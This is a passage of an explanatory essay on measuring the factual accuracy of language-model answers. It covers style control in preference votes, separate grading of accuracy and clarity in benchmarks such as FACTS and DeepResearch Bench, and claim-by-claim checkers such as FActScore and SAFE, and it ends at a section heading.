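Style control removes only the effects of features that someone has measured. Arena's original four features, for example, don't include varied vocabulary. In the French data, an answer whose vocabulary was one standard deviation more varied had 17% higher odds of winning, even after Zilinskas and colleagues controlled for length and formatting. Confidence, flattery and a knowledgeable tone may also win votes, and unless the regression has terms for them, their effects remain in the model's estimated strength. Each added feature may also remove some substance, because varied vocabulary, for example, can come from precise technical terms.

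The correction also averages over people with different preferences. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that an answer with a table beats an otherwise identical one 54% of the time, yet 42% of users prefer the answer without it. About 9% of users prefer shorter answers. The effect can also differ between situations. In the French arena, the advantage of bold type was about 75% smaller in multi-turn conversations than in single-turn ones. A single coefficient for each feature will overcorrect some votes and undercorrect others.

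Most importantly, the procedure doesn't check facts. If a visitor who doesn't know Marie Curie's dates votes for the polished answer with the wrong year, style control reduces the model's credit because the answer was long and had a heading, but the model still gains from the vote. Had both answers been equally long and equally well formatted, the vote would have counted in full.

Accuracy affects votes, but mainly when an answer is badly wrong. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that, with style and model held fixed, an answer scoring 7 out of 10 for accuracy beats one scoring 3 about 73% of the time, while a perfect answer beats one scoring 7 only 57% of the time. Mistakes by the accuracy judge may make this effect look smaller than it is. Still, the estimates suggest that a perfect answer is slightly more likely to lose than win against one that scores 7 but is a standard deviation longer.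 Removing the effect of length would return the perfect answer's chance of winning to 57%.

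## The case for grading each quality separately

Style control starts from a single verdict and estimates how much of it came from presentation. Another view is that evaluators should grade each quality separately instead of asking for a single verdict. If one grader reports only whether an answer is accurate and another reports only whether it reads well, no one has to estimate the effect of style afterwards.

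### Answers with planted errors

Wu and Aji (2023) made an early case for this view in *Style Over Substance* by testing graders on answers with known faults. They had GPT-4 write 12 kinds of answer to each of 40 general questions, then checked and edited the answers by hand. The 12 kinds were six types of answer, each written at about 100 words and about 50. Four types varied in accuracy, with no errors, one minor factual error, several minor errors or several major ones. The other two had no factual errors but imitated the spelling or grammar mistakes of someone learning English. One answer with major errors recommended coping with stress by drinking ten cups of coffee a day and practising "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

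Crowd workers, GPT-4 and Claude-1 (an early Anthropic model) compared each kind of answer with every other kind in both orders, which made 5,280 comparisons. Twenty better-qualified annotators, whom Wu and Aji call experts, judged a sample of 200 of these. Each kind of answer then received an Elo rating, as if it were a separate model. The last column of the table comes from a second round in which GPT-4 judged only accuracy.

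| Kind of answer | Crowd, one verdict | Experts, one verdict | GPT-4, one verdict | GPT-4, accuracy only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1200 |
| Correct, short | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1158 |
| Several minor errors, long | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 993 |
| Several major errors, long | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 794 |
| Correct but ungrammatical, long | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 1018 |

When asked for a single verdict, the crowd workers rated long answers with major errors above short correct ones. GPT-4 penalised major errors more heavily than they did, but it still rated those answers above correct ones with bad grammar. It also preferred long answers with several minor errors to short correct ones.

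Wu and Aji proposed replacing a single overall rating with three, modelled on the adequacy and fluency scales used to evaluate machine translation. Accuracy covers factual correctness and logical consistency, helpfulness covers relevance and depth, and language covers clarity, grammar and tone. When GPT-4 judged accuracy alone, short correct answers rose from 110 points below long answers with several minor errors to 165 points above them.

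The crowd workers did not improve. Their accuracy ratings for short answers were 963 when the answers were correct and 955 when they contained several major errors. Asking about accuracy separately does not help a grader who doesn't know the facts and doesn't look them up.

### Choices in building the graders

A developer who wants separate grades can ask a judge for all of them in one call or make a separate call for each. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends asking in one call for scores from 1 to 5 on accuracy, completeness, clarity and conciseness, and then for a winner. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has the judge grade one criterion at a time by default to avoid halo effects, in which a good impression of one quality raises the marks for others. Psychologists have documented halo effects in human ratings since 1920.

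*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) defines a related problem, rubric interference, in which a judge's verdict on one criterion depends on which other criteria are in the list. An ideal judge would satisfy

M(c, R)[r] = M(c, R′)[r]

Here M is the judge, *c* is the conversation, *r* is one criterion, and R and R′ are any two lists that include *r*. Separate calls prevent this kind of interference because each list has only one item, but a rubric with 20 criteria then needs 20 calls.

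Wu and Aji compared rating three qualities in one call with rating each in a separate call. When GPT-4 rated all three together, its accuracy ratings put long answers with one minor factual error 75 points above short correct answers. With separate calls, it put the long answers 38 points below. Bad grammar lowered the accuracy rating of long correct answers by 373 points in the combined call and by 182 in the separate one, so separate calls did not remove the halo effect completely. These results are direct evidence for separate calls, though they come from one old model and 40 questions.

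Each grader also needs a scale. A yes-or-no criterion suits a fact that an answer either states or omits, while a scale from 1 to 5 suits a matter of degree, such as clarity. *GIM* (2026), a test of tasks that combine several mental skills, advises that each criterion should be clear, test exactly one thing, be measurable as met or unmet, and not depend on other criteria. It also allows partial credit. Each mark on a scale from 1 to 5 needs a description, or two judges may mean different things by a 3. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't come from a trial comparing the two scales.

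There is better evidence on a third option, comparing two answers on one quality. In *CompareDR*, a test of AI-written research reports, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had a model edit reports so that particular qualities got better, got worse or stayed the same, and human reviewers confirmed the changes. A method that judges readability mainly by comparing reports side by side correctly identified the direction in 21 of 25 cases, while scoring each report alone from 1 to 5 did so in 6. For quality of evidence, scoring reports alone did slightly better, with 9 of 18 cases against 8. The experimenters tuned both methods' thresholds on these same cases, so the success rates may be too high, but the gap for readability is large. The gap is also plausible, because seeing which of two reports reads better is easier than deciding whether one deserves a 4.

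More evidence supports giving the accuracy grader a reference answer. In the mathematics experiment by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 accepted far fewer wrong answers when it had a reference solution. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found a smaller benefit for long research reports. Its judge agreed with experts on 71.3% of pairs of reports with a reference report and 66.6% without one. But this second result concerns overall quality, and the reference was another AI-written report that nobody had certified as correct. The reference probably helped by giving the judge a standard, since judges that scored reports in isolation tended to give them all high marks.

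Another proposal is to rewrite every answer in a common plain form before grading its accuracy, so that the grader never sees the headings or the confident tone. The evidence for this is thin. Du and colleagues remove citation formatting before they grade a report's quality, because long or complex citations can distort the judge's scores, but their comparison of methods doesn't include a version without this step. CompareDR turns each report into a map of its claims, conditions and reasons, although the judge can still consult the original text. The full method matched 69 of a human reviewer's 80 choices between reports, compared with 67 for a judge that only read both reports. That difference is too small to show a benefit, and the two methods differed in other ways. Rewriting can also make the accuracy grade wrong, because the rewriting model may correct a wrong date or drop a "probably"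 from the original answer.

Finally, a developer can withhold the reference answer and any fact-check results from the clarity grader, as was done with Carroll's readers when they rated intelligibility. This is reasonable, but it may help less when the grader is a language model, which has often learned the facts in training. In Wu and Aji's experiment, GPT-4 rated language without a reference answer, yet it gave long correct answers 1415 and long answers with major errors 995. Part of that gap may be legitimate, because their definition of language included coherence, and errors such as advice to practise Floga make an answer less coherent.

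### Coverage and contradiction in the FACTS Leaderboard

Accuracy can be split into avoiding false statements and including what the reader needs. An answer may contain no false statements because it says almost nothing, or it may include everything the reader needs along with a serious mistake. *The FACTS Leaderboard*, by Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, addresses this with four tests that Google published in December 2025.

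One of the tests has about 1,500 questions about images. For each question, human annotators list the essential facts, which a satisfactory answer must include, and other relevant facts that it may leave out. A judge then gives a coverage verdict on whether the answer includes the essential facts, and a no-contradiction verdict on whether anything in it conflicts with either list, common knowledge or the image. An answer counts as accurate only if it passes both.

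In one example, a model described a mural and included all four essential facts, but it failed because it also said the artist's signature was in white when it was in black. Extra detail can therefore lower a model's score under this scheme, whereas it often wins votes under a preference score.

| Model | Coverage (%) | No contradiction (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.7 | 58.8 | 46.9 |
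| GPT-5 | 59.9 | 64.7 | 44.1 |
| Grok 4 | 57.8 | 32.0 | 25.7 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro included the essential facts more often than GPT-5 but also contradicted the evidence more often. Their final scores are within the margin of error of each other, so a reader who saw only those scores would miss these differences. Grok 4 covered almost as much as GPT-5, and its much lower final score comes mainly from contradictions.

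Cheng and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with those of human annotators and reported a macro F1 of 72.3 out of 100 for coverage and 78.2 for contradictions. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for passes and failures. Each F1 score combines how often the judge is right when it gives that verdict with how many of the cases deserving that verdict it finds. For coverage, they set the pass mark at half the essential facts.

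These figures are respectable but leave room for many mistakes. Human annotators agreed with about 65% of the judge's failing grades for coverage and about 63% of the contradictions it reported. The judge was stricter than the annotators on both, so the models' true scores are probably somewhat higher. This would distort the models' ranking only if the judge was stricter with some models than with others.

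Another FACTS test, called grounding, works in two stages. The model receives a document of up to 32,000 tokens and a request, such as to answer a question or summarize the document, and is told to use only that document. In the first stage, two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, each decide whether the document supports every claim in the answer that needs support. A single unsupported claim fails the answer. The score at this stage is the average of the two judges' pass rates.

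A model could do well in the first stage by being vague. Asked why a company's revenue fell, it might reply, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The document supports this, but the reply gives no reasons. In the second stage, the judges therefore decide whether the answer properly addresses the request. If it doesn't, it counts as inaccurate even if the document supports it.

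Choosing first-stage judges by their overall agreement with people can favor the worse judge, because most answers deserve to pass. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a judge in an earlier version of the test, agreed with people on 81% of 320 answers but rarely caught an unsupported one. The new judges agreed on only 76% and 72%, but they were much better at finding unsupported answers, so their macro F1 was higher, at about 65.

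FACTS doesn't grade style, so well-organised and clumsy answers get the same score if their content is the same. This suits a test of factual accuracy, but a customer can't use the scores to tell which model is pleasant to read.

### Report quality and citation accuracy

Du and colleagues give presentation and sources separate scores. Their test is for deep research agents, AI systems that search the web in many steps and write a long report with citations. Specialists wrote its 100 tasks, which cover 22 fields and are half in Chinese and half in English.

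One set of scores, RACE, measures report quality. For each task, a judge gives weights to comprehensiveness, depth, instruction-following and readability, and writes specific criteria for each. It then reads the report beside a reference report and scores both on every criterion. The final score is T / (T + R), where T is the report's weighted total and R is the reference's. The leaderboard multiplies this by 100, so a report as good as the reference scores 50.

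The other set, FACT, measures citations. A model extracts each statement that has a cited web page and removes duplicates. It then reads each page and decides whether the page supports the statement. Citation accuracy is the share of statements judged to be supported, averaged over the tasks.

| Agent | RACE score | Citation accuracy (%) | Supported statements per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 48.9 | 81.4 | 111.2 |
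| OpenAI Deep Research | 47.0 | 78.0 | 40.8 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 42.3 | 90.2 | 31.3 |
| Grok Deeper Search | 40.2 | 83.6 | 8.2 |

The two agents whose reports scored highest on RACE had the lowest citation accuracy. Gemini's reports had more than three times as many supported statements as Perplexity's, but a rough calculation from the averages suggests that each also had about 25 unsupported ones, compared with three or four in each of Perplexity's. Someone looking for leads might choose Gemini, while someone copying a cited figure into a document would be safer with Perplexity.

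Scores from 2026 include wider gaps. *O-Researcher* (2026), from the phone maker OPPO, describes training an open model to write research reports. The model's RACE score rose from 33.4 to 48.5 while its citation accuracy fell from 44.3% to 32.0%, although supported statements per report nearly tripled. OAgents-DR, another system in the comparison, had the highest RACE score (50.8) but a citation accuracy of 37.0%. A single quality score would have hidden both systems' weakness in citation accuracy.

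Both sets of scores can still miss false statements. None of RACE's four qualities is accuracy, so a thorough and readable report could score well despite false statements unless the judge happened to notice them. FACT checks statements only against the pages they cite. It ignores statements without a citation, and it passes a false statement if the cited page contains the same mistake.

The comparison of RACE with human experts has a similar limit. RACE agreed with the experts on slightly more pairs of reports than the experts did with one another, while a judge that scored reports directly, without criteria or a reference, agreed with them on only 58.9%. This suggests that using separate criteria helps, even though RACE applies them all in one call. But the experts spent about an hour and a half on each set of four reports. That is roughly 20 minutes per report, too little to check a hundred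 citations, so their agreement is little evidence of whether the reports were true.

### Limiting what a fact check can affect

Looking up facts during grading creates a new way for one grade to affect another. A judge that finds a wrong figure in a report may also lower its grade for organisation. CompareDR has rules to prevent this. Wu and colleagues grade reports from nine systems on 40 tasks, using 1,099 criteria that cover responsiveness, evidence, reasoning, synthesis and readability.

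When the judge scores a single report, its instructions list the criteria for which it may not request an outside check. For criteria that depend on evidence, it must choose one claim to check if the report contains a suitable one. For any other criterion, it may request a check only if the result could change the score. Each request must quote the exact passage and explain how the score depends on it. Another model then reads the cited sources, searches further if necessary, and returns its findings for that criterion. The readability comparisons use the original reports without these findings.

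In one case, a report on removing alcohol from wine described the operating conditions of one process but cited a study of another. After the check, the report's score on an evidence criterion fell from 4 to 3, but under these rules the mistake could not lower its readability score.

The checks were expensive and did not improve overall agreement with the human reviewer, which was 69 of 80 pairs with or without them. But this is a poor test of the checks, because the reviewer received the question, definitions of the qualities and the two reports, but none of the checks' findings. If the reviewer didn't look up the sources, even a perfect fact check would have had little chance to raise agreement. Agreement was in fact lowest for evidence, at 59%, and highest for reasoning, at 79%. An accuracy grader needs to be compared with people who have checked the facts. The checking model also made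 errors, such as confusing publication years and lowering scores because it couldn't open a source.

Separate scores were informative here too. ChatGPT Deep Research and LongCat-DeepResearch finished almost level, with 83.1 and 82.6 points, but LongCat led by 7.8 points in reasoning and trailed by 5.7 in readability. (Several of the researchers work for Meituan, which makes LongCat.)

*DR³-Eval* (Xie, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports factual accuracy, citation coverage, depth, recall of information and instruction-following as separate measures. Checks against the live web are hard to repeat because pages change, so the paper gives each task a fixed collection of documents, some of them misleading or irrelevant.

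### A specification for a medical answer

The following sketch combines these choices for one question. Suppose an adult asks a chatbot how much paracetamol they can take for a headache. A clinician would first write the reference from a current guideline, much as physicians write the rubrics for HealthBench. For illustration, the essential facts might be:

- a single dose is one or two 500 mg tablets
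- doses should be at least four hours apart
- the maximum is eight tablets, or 4 g, in 24 hours
- paracetamol in other medicines, such as cold remedies, counts towards the maximum
- people who have liver disease or weigh less than 50 kg should ask about a lower limit

The clinician could add non-essential facts, for example that Americans call the drug acetaminophen. The grading then has five steps.

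| Step | What the grader receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Plain form | The original answer | Numbered statements that keep every number, condition and hedge |
| Coverage | The question, the statements and one essential fact per call | Yes or no for that fact |
| Contradiction | The question, all the statements and the whole reference | Conflicts with the reference, and medical claims that it doesn't settle |
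| Outside check | Each unsettled claim and the guideline | Supported, contradicted or unresolved |
| Clarity | The question and the original answer | A mark from 1 to 5 |

Only the contradiction grader can request an outside check, and the clarity grader never receives the result. Under its instructions, the clarity grader assumes that the content is correct and gives a 5 to an answer that a worried reader could follow at once, a 3 to one that needs a second reading, and a 1 to one that leaves the reader unsure what to do. To compare two models, the clarity grader would read their answers side by side, once in each order.

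An answer passes on substance if it includes every essential fact and contradicts nothing. A person decides any unresolved claims. The clarity mark is reported beside this result and can't change it, so the method doesn't determine how to rank two answers that both pass.

Suppose an answer says, under a neat heading: "Take two tablets every four hours until the headache goes. Ask a pharmacist first if you have liver disease or weigh under 50 kg." It gets a 5 for clarity and includes three of the five essential facts. It would pass on coverage if the pass mark were half, as in the validation of FACTS. That pass mark is too lenient for a question about doses, since one of the missing facts is the daily maximum.

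The contradiction is more serious. Two tablets every four hours comes to 12 tablets a day, four more than the maximum. But the dose and the interval each match the reference, so a grader that compared the answer with one fact at a time could miss the problem. The contradiction grader therefore receives everything in one call, despite the evidence in favour of separate calls.

Before using the graders, the developer should have clinicians grade a sample of the same answers and publish how well the two sets of grades agree, separately for passes and failures. Two further tests would show whether the grades are separate. Changing "eight tablets" to "twelve tablets" in a correct answer should lead to a verdict of contradiction but leave the clarity mark unchanged. Adding headings and bold type to an answer may change the clarity mark but should not change any verdict on coverage or contradiction.

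## The case for checking an answer claim by claim

In the paracetamol example, a grader turns the answer into plain statements before anyone judges its accuracy. Some researchers base the whole measurement on that step. They reason that only a statement can be true or false, so an evaluator should pick out the statements in an answer, check each one against outside evidence and count the results. A checker that receives only the sentence "Marie Curie won her first Nobel Prize in 1911" can't be swayed by the heading above it or the confident paragraph around it.

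Counting claims also suits long answers, which are usually right in some places and wrong in others. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found that ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 separate facts on average, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. A single verdict on the whole answer hides that mixture. For example, the first stage of Google's grounding test fails an answer whether 1 or 40 of its 50 claims are unsupported.

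### From a paragraph to a number

The polished answer about Marie Curie is short enough to take through the whole procedure: "Marie Curie, one of the most celebrated scientists in history, won her first Nobel Prize in 1911. The award, in chemistry, honoured her discovery of radium and polonium and secured her place as a pioneer for women in science."

A language model first splits the text into claims, each with one piece of information. Here it might list six:

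- Marie Curie is one of the most celebrated scientists in history
- she won her first Nobel Prize in 1911
- the award was in chemistry
- the award honoured her discovery of radium
- the award honoured her discovery of polonium
- the award secured her place as a pioneer for women in science

Next, the model rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone. Replacing "she" with "Marie Curie" is easy. Replacing "the award" is harder, because the answer describes it both as her first Nobel Prize and as the 1911 prize, which were different prizes. The model has to choose one description, and the text gives no basis for the choice.

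The model then drops claims that nobody could check. "One of the most celebrated scientists in history" is praise, and whether a prize "secured her place as a pioneer" is a matter of opinion, so four claims remain. A stricter filter might also remove claims irrelevant to the question.

The system then looks for evidence on each remaining claim. It may search a fixed collection such as Wikipedia or use a search engine, and it may read whole pages or only the snippets in the search results. Any reliable source will show that Curie won the physics prize in 1903 and the chemistry prize in 1911, the second for discovering radium and polonium.

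A model labels each claim by comparing it with the evidence. Some systems use two labels, supported and unsupported. Others separate claims that the evidence contradicts from claims it doesn't settle. This distinction matters for obscure subjects, because a true claim may have no evidence online. The last step is to combine the labels into a score, the simplest being claim precision, the share of checked claims that the evidence supports.

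| Claim | "The award" rewritten as "the 1911 prize" | "The award" rewritten as "her first prize" |
|---|---|---|
| Her first Nobel Prize came in 1911 | False | False |
| The award was in chemistry | True | False |
| The award was for discovering radium | True | False |
| The award was for discovering polonium | True | False |
| Claim precision | 0.75 | 0 |

The same answer, checked against the same evidence, gets 0.75 or 0 depending on how the model rewrote two words. The terse answer, "1903, physics", has a precision of 1 on either reading, as long as the rewriting model is also given the question. Without the question, the model can't turn that answer into claims about Marie Curie.

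### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

FActScore made this procedure a standard tool. For an answer *y* and a source of knowledge *C*, it calculates

f(y) = (claims in y that C supports) / (all claims in y)

A model's score is the average of f(y) over only the prompts it answers. Min and colleagues asked models for biographies of people who have Wikipedia pages and used Wikipedia as *C*. Biographies are convenient because they consist mostly of specific facts that people seldom dispute. Human annotators scored InstructGPT at 42.5%, ChatGPT at 58.3% and Perplexity AI, which could search the web, at 71.5%.

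Paying people to check one biography cost about $4, so Min and colleagues also automated the work. Their program retrieves passages from Wikipedia and uses a language model to check whether they support each claim. The best versions estimated a system's overall score to within two percentage points of the score from human checkers. But an accurate overall score doesn't show that each claim was judged correctly, because wrong passes and wrong failures can cancel out. Scattered disagreements cancel out in the same way when a judge reproduces Arena's ranking.

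A model can also get a perfect FActScore by making only one safe claim. The paper's software therefore multiplies the score of any answer with fewer than 10 claims by e^(1 − 10/n), where *n* is the number of claims. An answer with five claims, all true, scores 0.37 instead of 1.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-form factuality in large language models*, extended the method beyond biographies. They had GPT-4 write LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts on 38 topics that ask for detailed answers. Their checker, SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), splits an answer into claims, rewrites each one so that it makes sense by itself, and discards any that are irrelevant. It then runs a series of Google searches for each remaining claim, basing each query on the earlier results. On about 16,000 claims from the FActScore biographies, SAFE's verdicts matched those of the human annotators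 72% of the time, at about a twentieth of the cost.

VeriScore, by Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), extracts only claims that can be verified. The earlier methods FActScore and SAFE treat everything they extract as a fact to be verified, which works for biographies but works poorly on answers full of advice, opinion and hypothetical cases. VeriScore also shows the extracting model each sentence together with its neighbours, so that the claims are self-contained from the start. People who compared the extracted claims across eight kinds of writing found VeriScore's more sensible than those of the earlier methods. Song and colleagues also found that a model's score on one kind of task, such as writing biographies, doesn't necessarily predict its score on another.

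### Rewarding an answer for saying enough

Wei and colleagues wanted a score that would penalise a model for saying too little, so they combined precision with a measure of quantity. If *S* is the number of supported claims in an answer and *N* the number of unsupported ones, then

precision = S / (S + N)

recall at K = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

*K* is the number of supported claims a reader is assumed to want. An answer with no supported claims scores 0. Suppose an answer makes 10 claims, the evidence supports 8, and *K* is 16. Precision is 0.8, recall is 8/16, or 0.5, and F1@16 is 0.8/1.3, or about 0.62.

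The result depends heavily on *K*. The same answer has a recall of 1 and scores 0.89 when *K* is 8, but scores 0.22 when *K* is 64. Wei and colleagues reported results for 64, the median number of facts in the answers they studied, and for 178, the maximum. VeriScore sets *K* for each kind of task to the median number of claims that models make on it. This is more reasonable, since a question about a date doesn't need 64 facts.

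Until an answer has *K* supported claims, the formula rewards length. An answer with 16 supported claims and 16 unsupported ones has a precision of 0.5, but its recall at 16 is 1, so it scores 0.67 and beats the answer with 8 supported claims out of 10. A customer who wants to trust what they read would surely prefer the shorter one.

"Recall" is also a misleading name. In most fields it means the share of relevant items that a search has found, but here any true and relevant claim counts towards *K*, whether or not the reader needed it. With *K* at 4 and the more lenient rewriting of "the award", the polished answer about Curie has a precision, recall and F1 of 0.75. The terse answer has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, which give an F1 of 0.67, so the polished answer again scores higher despite giving the wrong year. Measuring coverage properly requires a list of the facts that a good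 answer needs, like the essential facts in Google's FACTS tests, and somebody has to write that list for every question.

### OpenAI's two graders

AI companies now use claim checking to report how often their models state falsehoods, which they usually call hallucination. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's safety tests, describes the method in unusual detail. OpenAI used two graders, one for public test questions and one for prompts that resemble ordinary ChatGPT conversations.

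The public questions came from LongFact and FActScore. OpenAI's o3 model first lists the factual claims in an answer. It is instructed to write each claim as a single self-contained sentence, replace pronouns with names, leave out fiction and anything irrelevant to the question, and list a repeated claim only once. In the example o3 receives, two sentences about Barack Obama become six claims, including that he is an American politician, that he is an attorney and that he served from 2009 to 2017.

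A program then groups the claims into batches of ten. Another instance of o3 receives each batch along with the original question and answer, searches the web up to three times per claim, and marks each claim true, false or unsure. It must record the address of each page it relied on and the relevant excerpt. To guard against mistakes in the first step, OpenAI tells the checker not to count an error if the evidence contradicts o3's rewritten claim but not the original answer. On these questions, gpt-5-thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before it replies, made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3, whether or not the models could browse.

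Having o3 grade its own answers is less worrying than it sounds, because if it was lenient towards its own mistakes, the true gap between the models was wider than reported. How "unsure" claims were counted could matter more, and OpenAI doesn't explain it. If 16 of 20 claims are true, one is false and three are unsure, the error rate is 5% when only false claims count as errors, 6% when the unsure ones are left out and 20% when they count as errors. Counting unsure claims as errors would raise the rate most for a model that writes about obscure subjects.

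The other grader, an unnamed language model with web access, looks for major and minor errors. The first three columns below are OpenAI's results on the ChatGPT-like prompts with browsing on. The last two are rough estimates of F1@K, calculated from the averages in the other columns.

| Model | Incorrect claims (%) | Answers with a major error (%) | Correct claims per answer | F1@5 | F1@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
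| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5 | 4.8 | 7.2 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| o3 | 12.7 | 22.0 | 7.7 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6 | 11.6 | 5.9 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9 | 20.6 | 6.8 | 0.93 | 0.86 |

By these figures, gpt-5-thinking made about one wrong claim in every three answers, while o3 made slightly more than one per answer. gpt-5-thinking also made 0.5 fewer correct claims per answer, which seems a good trade. The trade is less clear for gpt-5-main, the faster version, which made about 0.4 fewer wrong claims per answer than GPT-4o but also 0.9 fewer correct ones. gpt-5-main did better if five correct claims are enough for a typical question, but GPT-4o did better if a reader wants eight. Publishing the number of correct claims beside the error rate lets readers see this trade-off, but unfortunately few developers do it.

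### What the 2026 cards report

A year later, the measurements had become harder to interpret. For its August 2026 update of GPT-5.6, OpenAI used three deliberately difficult sets of prompts: conversations that depend heavily on facts, conversations in which users had flagged an error by an earlier model, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. A grader with web access measured the share of claims with an error and the share of answers with at least one. GPT-5.6 Sol had error rates roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant on all three sets. For the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna, the reduction was over 60% on the medical, legal and financial questions but only about 30% on the other two sets.

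The flagged conversations somewhat favour new models. Each contains a mistake by an older model, and some of those mistakes happened by chance, so the same model might not repeat them on a second try. A new model can therefore look better on this set without being more accurate. The effect was probably minor for GPT-5.6 Sol, because it improved about as much on the two sets that OpenAI didn't build from flagged errors.

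In the hallucination section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI tests the model only on conversations in which users had flagged an error. It reports whether an answer contains any error and whether it repeats the flagged one, and finds that Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both. That section gives no error rate per claim, so it is hard to tell whether Astra's claims are more accurate or its answers are just shorter. A longer answer has more chances to go wrong. If each claim independently has a 2% chance of being false, an answer with 10 claims has an 18% chance of containing an error, and an answer with 50 claims has a 64% chance. A model can also avoid repeating a flagged error by not mentioning the subject.

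The hallucination rate in OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra changed twice. According to *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026), it was 4.2% when the page first appeared, 2% a few hours later and 4.2% again by the next day. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. Astra's rate was thus about a third of Sol's in one version of the page and about a fifth in the other. A spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version, the surrounding software and the run.

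That may be true, but a few percentage points is as much as Astra's entire rate. The two models' rates also fell and rose together, which looks more like a change in the test's settings than random variation. Outsiders can't tell which it was, because the card has "barely any details about the evaluation", as Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford told Forlini. It doesn't even give the number of questions.

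Anthropic's published factual tests include many short questions with a single answer, which can't be split into separate claims. *Honesty & Hallucinations* summarizes the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic restricted in April 2026. It reports that the model answered 60.1% of one set of hard questions correctly and was unsure on 12.9%, which leaves 27% wrong. Tests like these are easy to run and repeat. They measure what a model knows when asked directly, but not how many false details it adds when it writes a page.

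### What gets lost in the splitting

Critics of claim checking object first that a statement can change meaning outside its paragraph. The sentence "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in chemistry in 1903" is false. A splitter that aims for the smallest possible claims might turn it into "Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in chemistry" and "Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in 1903", which are both true. The paracetamol overdose arose in the same way, from a dose and an interval that were each correct on their own.

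Defenders reply that careless splitting causes this problem and that better tools can fix it. Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, argue that a claim should carry only enough context to stand alone, since added detail makes a claim harder to check and an error harder to locate. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, describe a splitter that extracts a claim only when it has high confidence in the right interpretation. It would avoid an arbitrary choice about "the award", but it would also leave out the sentence in which the answer went wrong. OpenAI's solution of showing the checker the original answer along with the claims seems better on this point. But the checker is then also exposed to the answer's headings and confident tone, which removes some of the protection against style.

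Studies so far suggest that the choice of splitter matters a good deal. Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, scored the same texts with different splitters and found that FActScore changed, because it counts the splitter's errors against the model that wrote the text. Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, found that splitting makes each check easier but introduces errors, so it sometimes improves fact-checking and sometimes makes it worse. Scores from different pipelines therefore can't be compared. Using the same splitter for every model helps, but it doesn't remove the problem if the splitter handles one model's writing style better than another's.

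### Padding with true statements

Claim precision gives every claim equal weight. If an answer makes four claims and two are wrong, its precision is 50%. Adding six true claims that everyone already knows raises it to 80% without telling the reader anything new. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Core* that obvious or repeated claims inflate FActScore this way.

Even unintentional padding can make style affect the score again. If the polished answer had begun "Marie Curie, the Polish-born physicist and chemist", the splitter would have found three more true claims, and precision on the kinder rewriting would have risen from 3 out of 4 to 6 out of 7. A model that writes ornately can therefore score higher than a plain one that makes the same mistake.

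Jiang and colleagues propose a filter that keeps only claims that are informative and don't repeat one another. OpenAI's instruction to list each claim once deals with repetition, but its own Obama example keeps "Barack Obama is an American politician", which most readers already know. Counting answers with a major error is a simpler defence, because no number of true statements can cancel the error. But a grader must decide which errors are major, which brings back some of the judgment that claim checking was meant to avoid. For most purposes that is acceptable, since a wrong dose should count for more than a wrong middle name.

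### True claims, false picture

An answer may mislead as a whole even when each claim is true and keeps its context. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, show this with biographies. When several people share a name, a model asked about that name may combine one person's birthplace with another's career. FActScore counts each fact as correct because it is true of somebody with that name, but the person described does not exist. Their revised measure groups the facts by the person they belong to, which solves this particular problem.

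Other cases are harder to solve. "The patient took the tablet on Monday. On Tuesday she collapsed" suggests a cause without stating one, and a checker will find two true claims. An account of a drug trial can report every benefit accurately and never mention the side effects. Better checking of individual claims won't catch this omission, because there is no claim to check. Supporters of the method can fairly answer that they set out to measure precision and that an evaluator should measure coverage as well. But then the claim-by-claim score is only part of an accuracy grade, and a developer who publishes it alone as "the hallucination rate" encourages readers to mistake it for the whole grade.

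### When the evidence is wrong

A label of "supported" means that some source agrees with the claim, and sources can be mistaken, out of date or copied from one another. Using a fixed source such as Wikipedia makes the standard clear and the test repeatable, but true claims that Wikipedia lacks count as failures. Web searches cover far more, but they include pages that repeat popular myths or that a language model wrote, and their results are harder to repeat because pages change.

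Nobody can remove this dependence, but evaluators can make it visible. Recording the page address and excerpt used for each label, as OpenAI requires of o3, lets a second person check the evidence and overrule the checker. A separate label for claims that the evidence doesn't settle keeps a gap in the source from counting as the model's mistake. Neither measure is much use to outsiders unless the developer publishes the records.

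### Who is right when people disagree with the checker?

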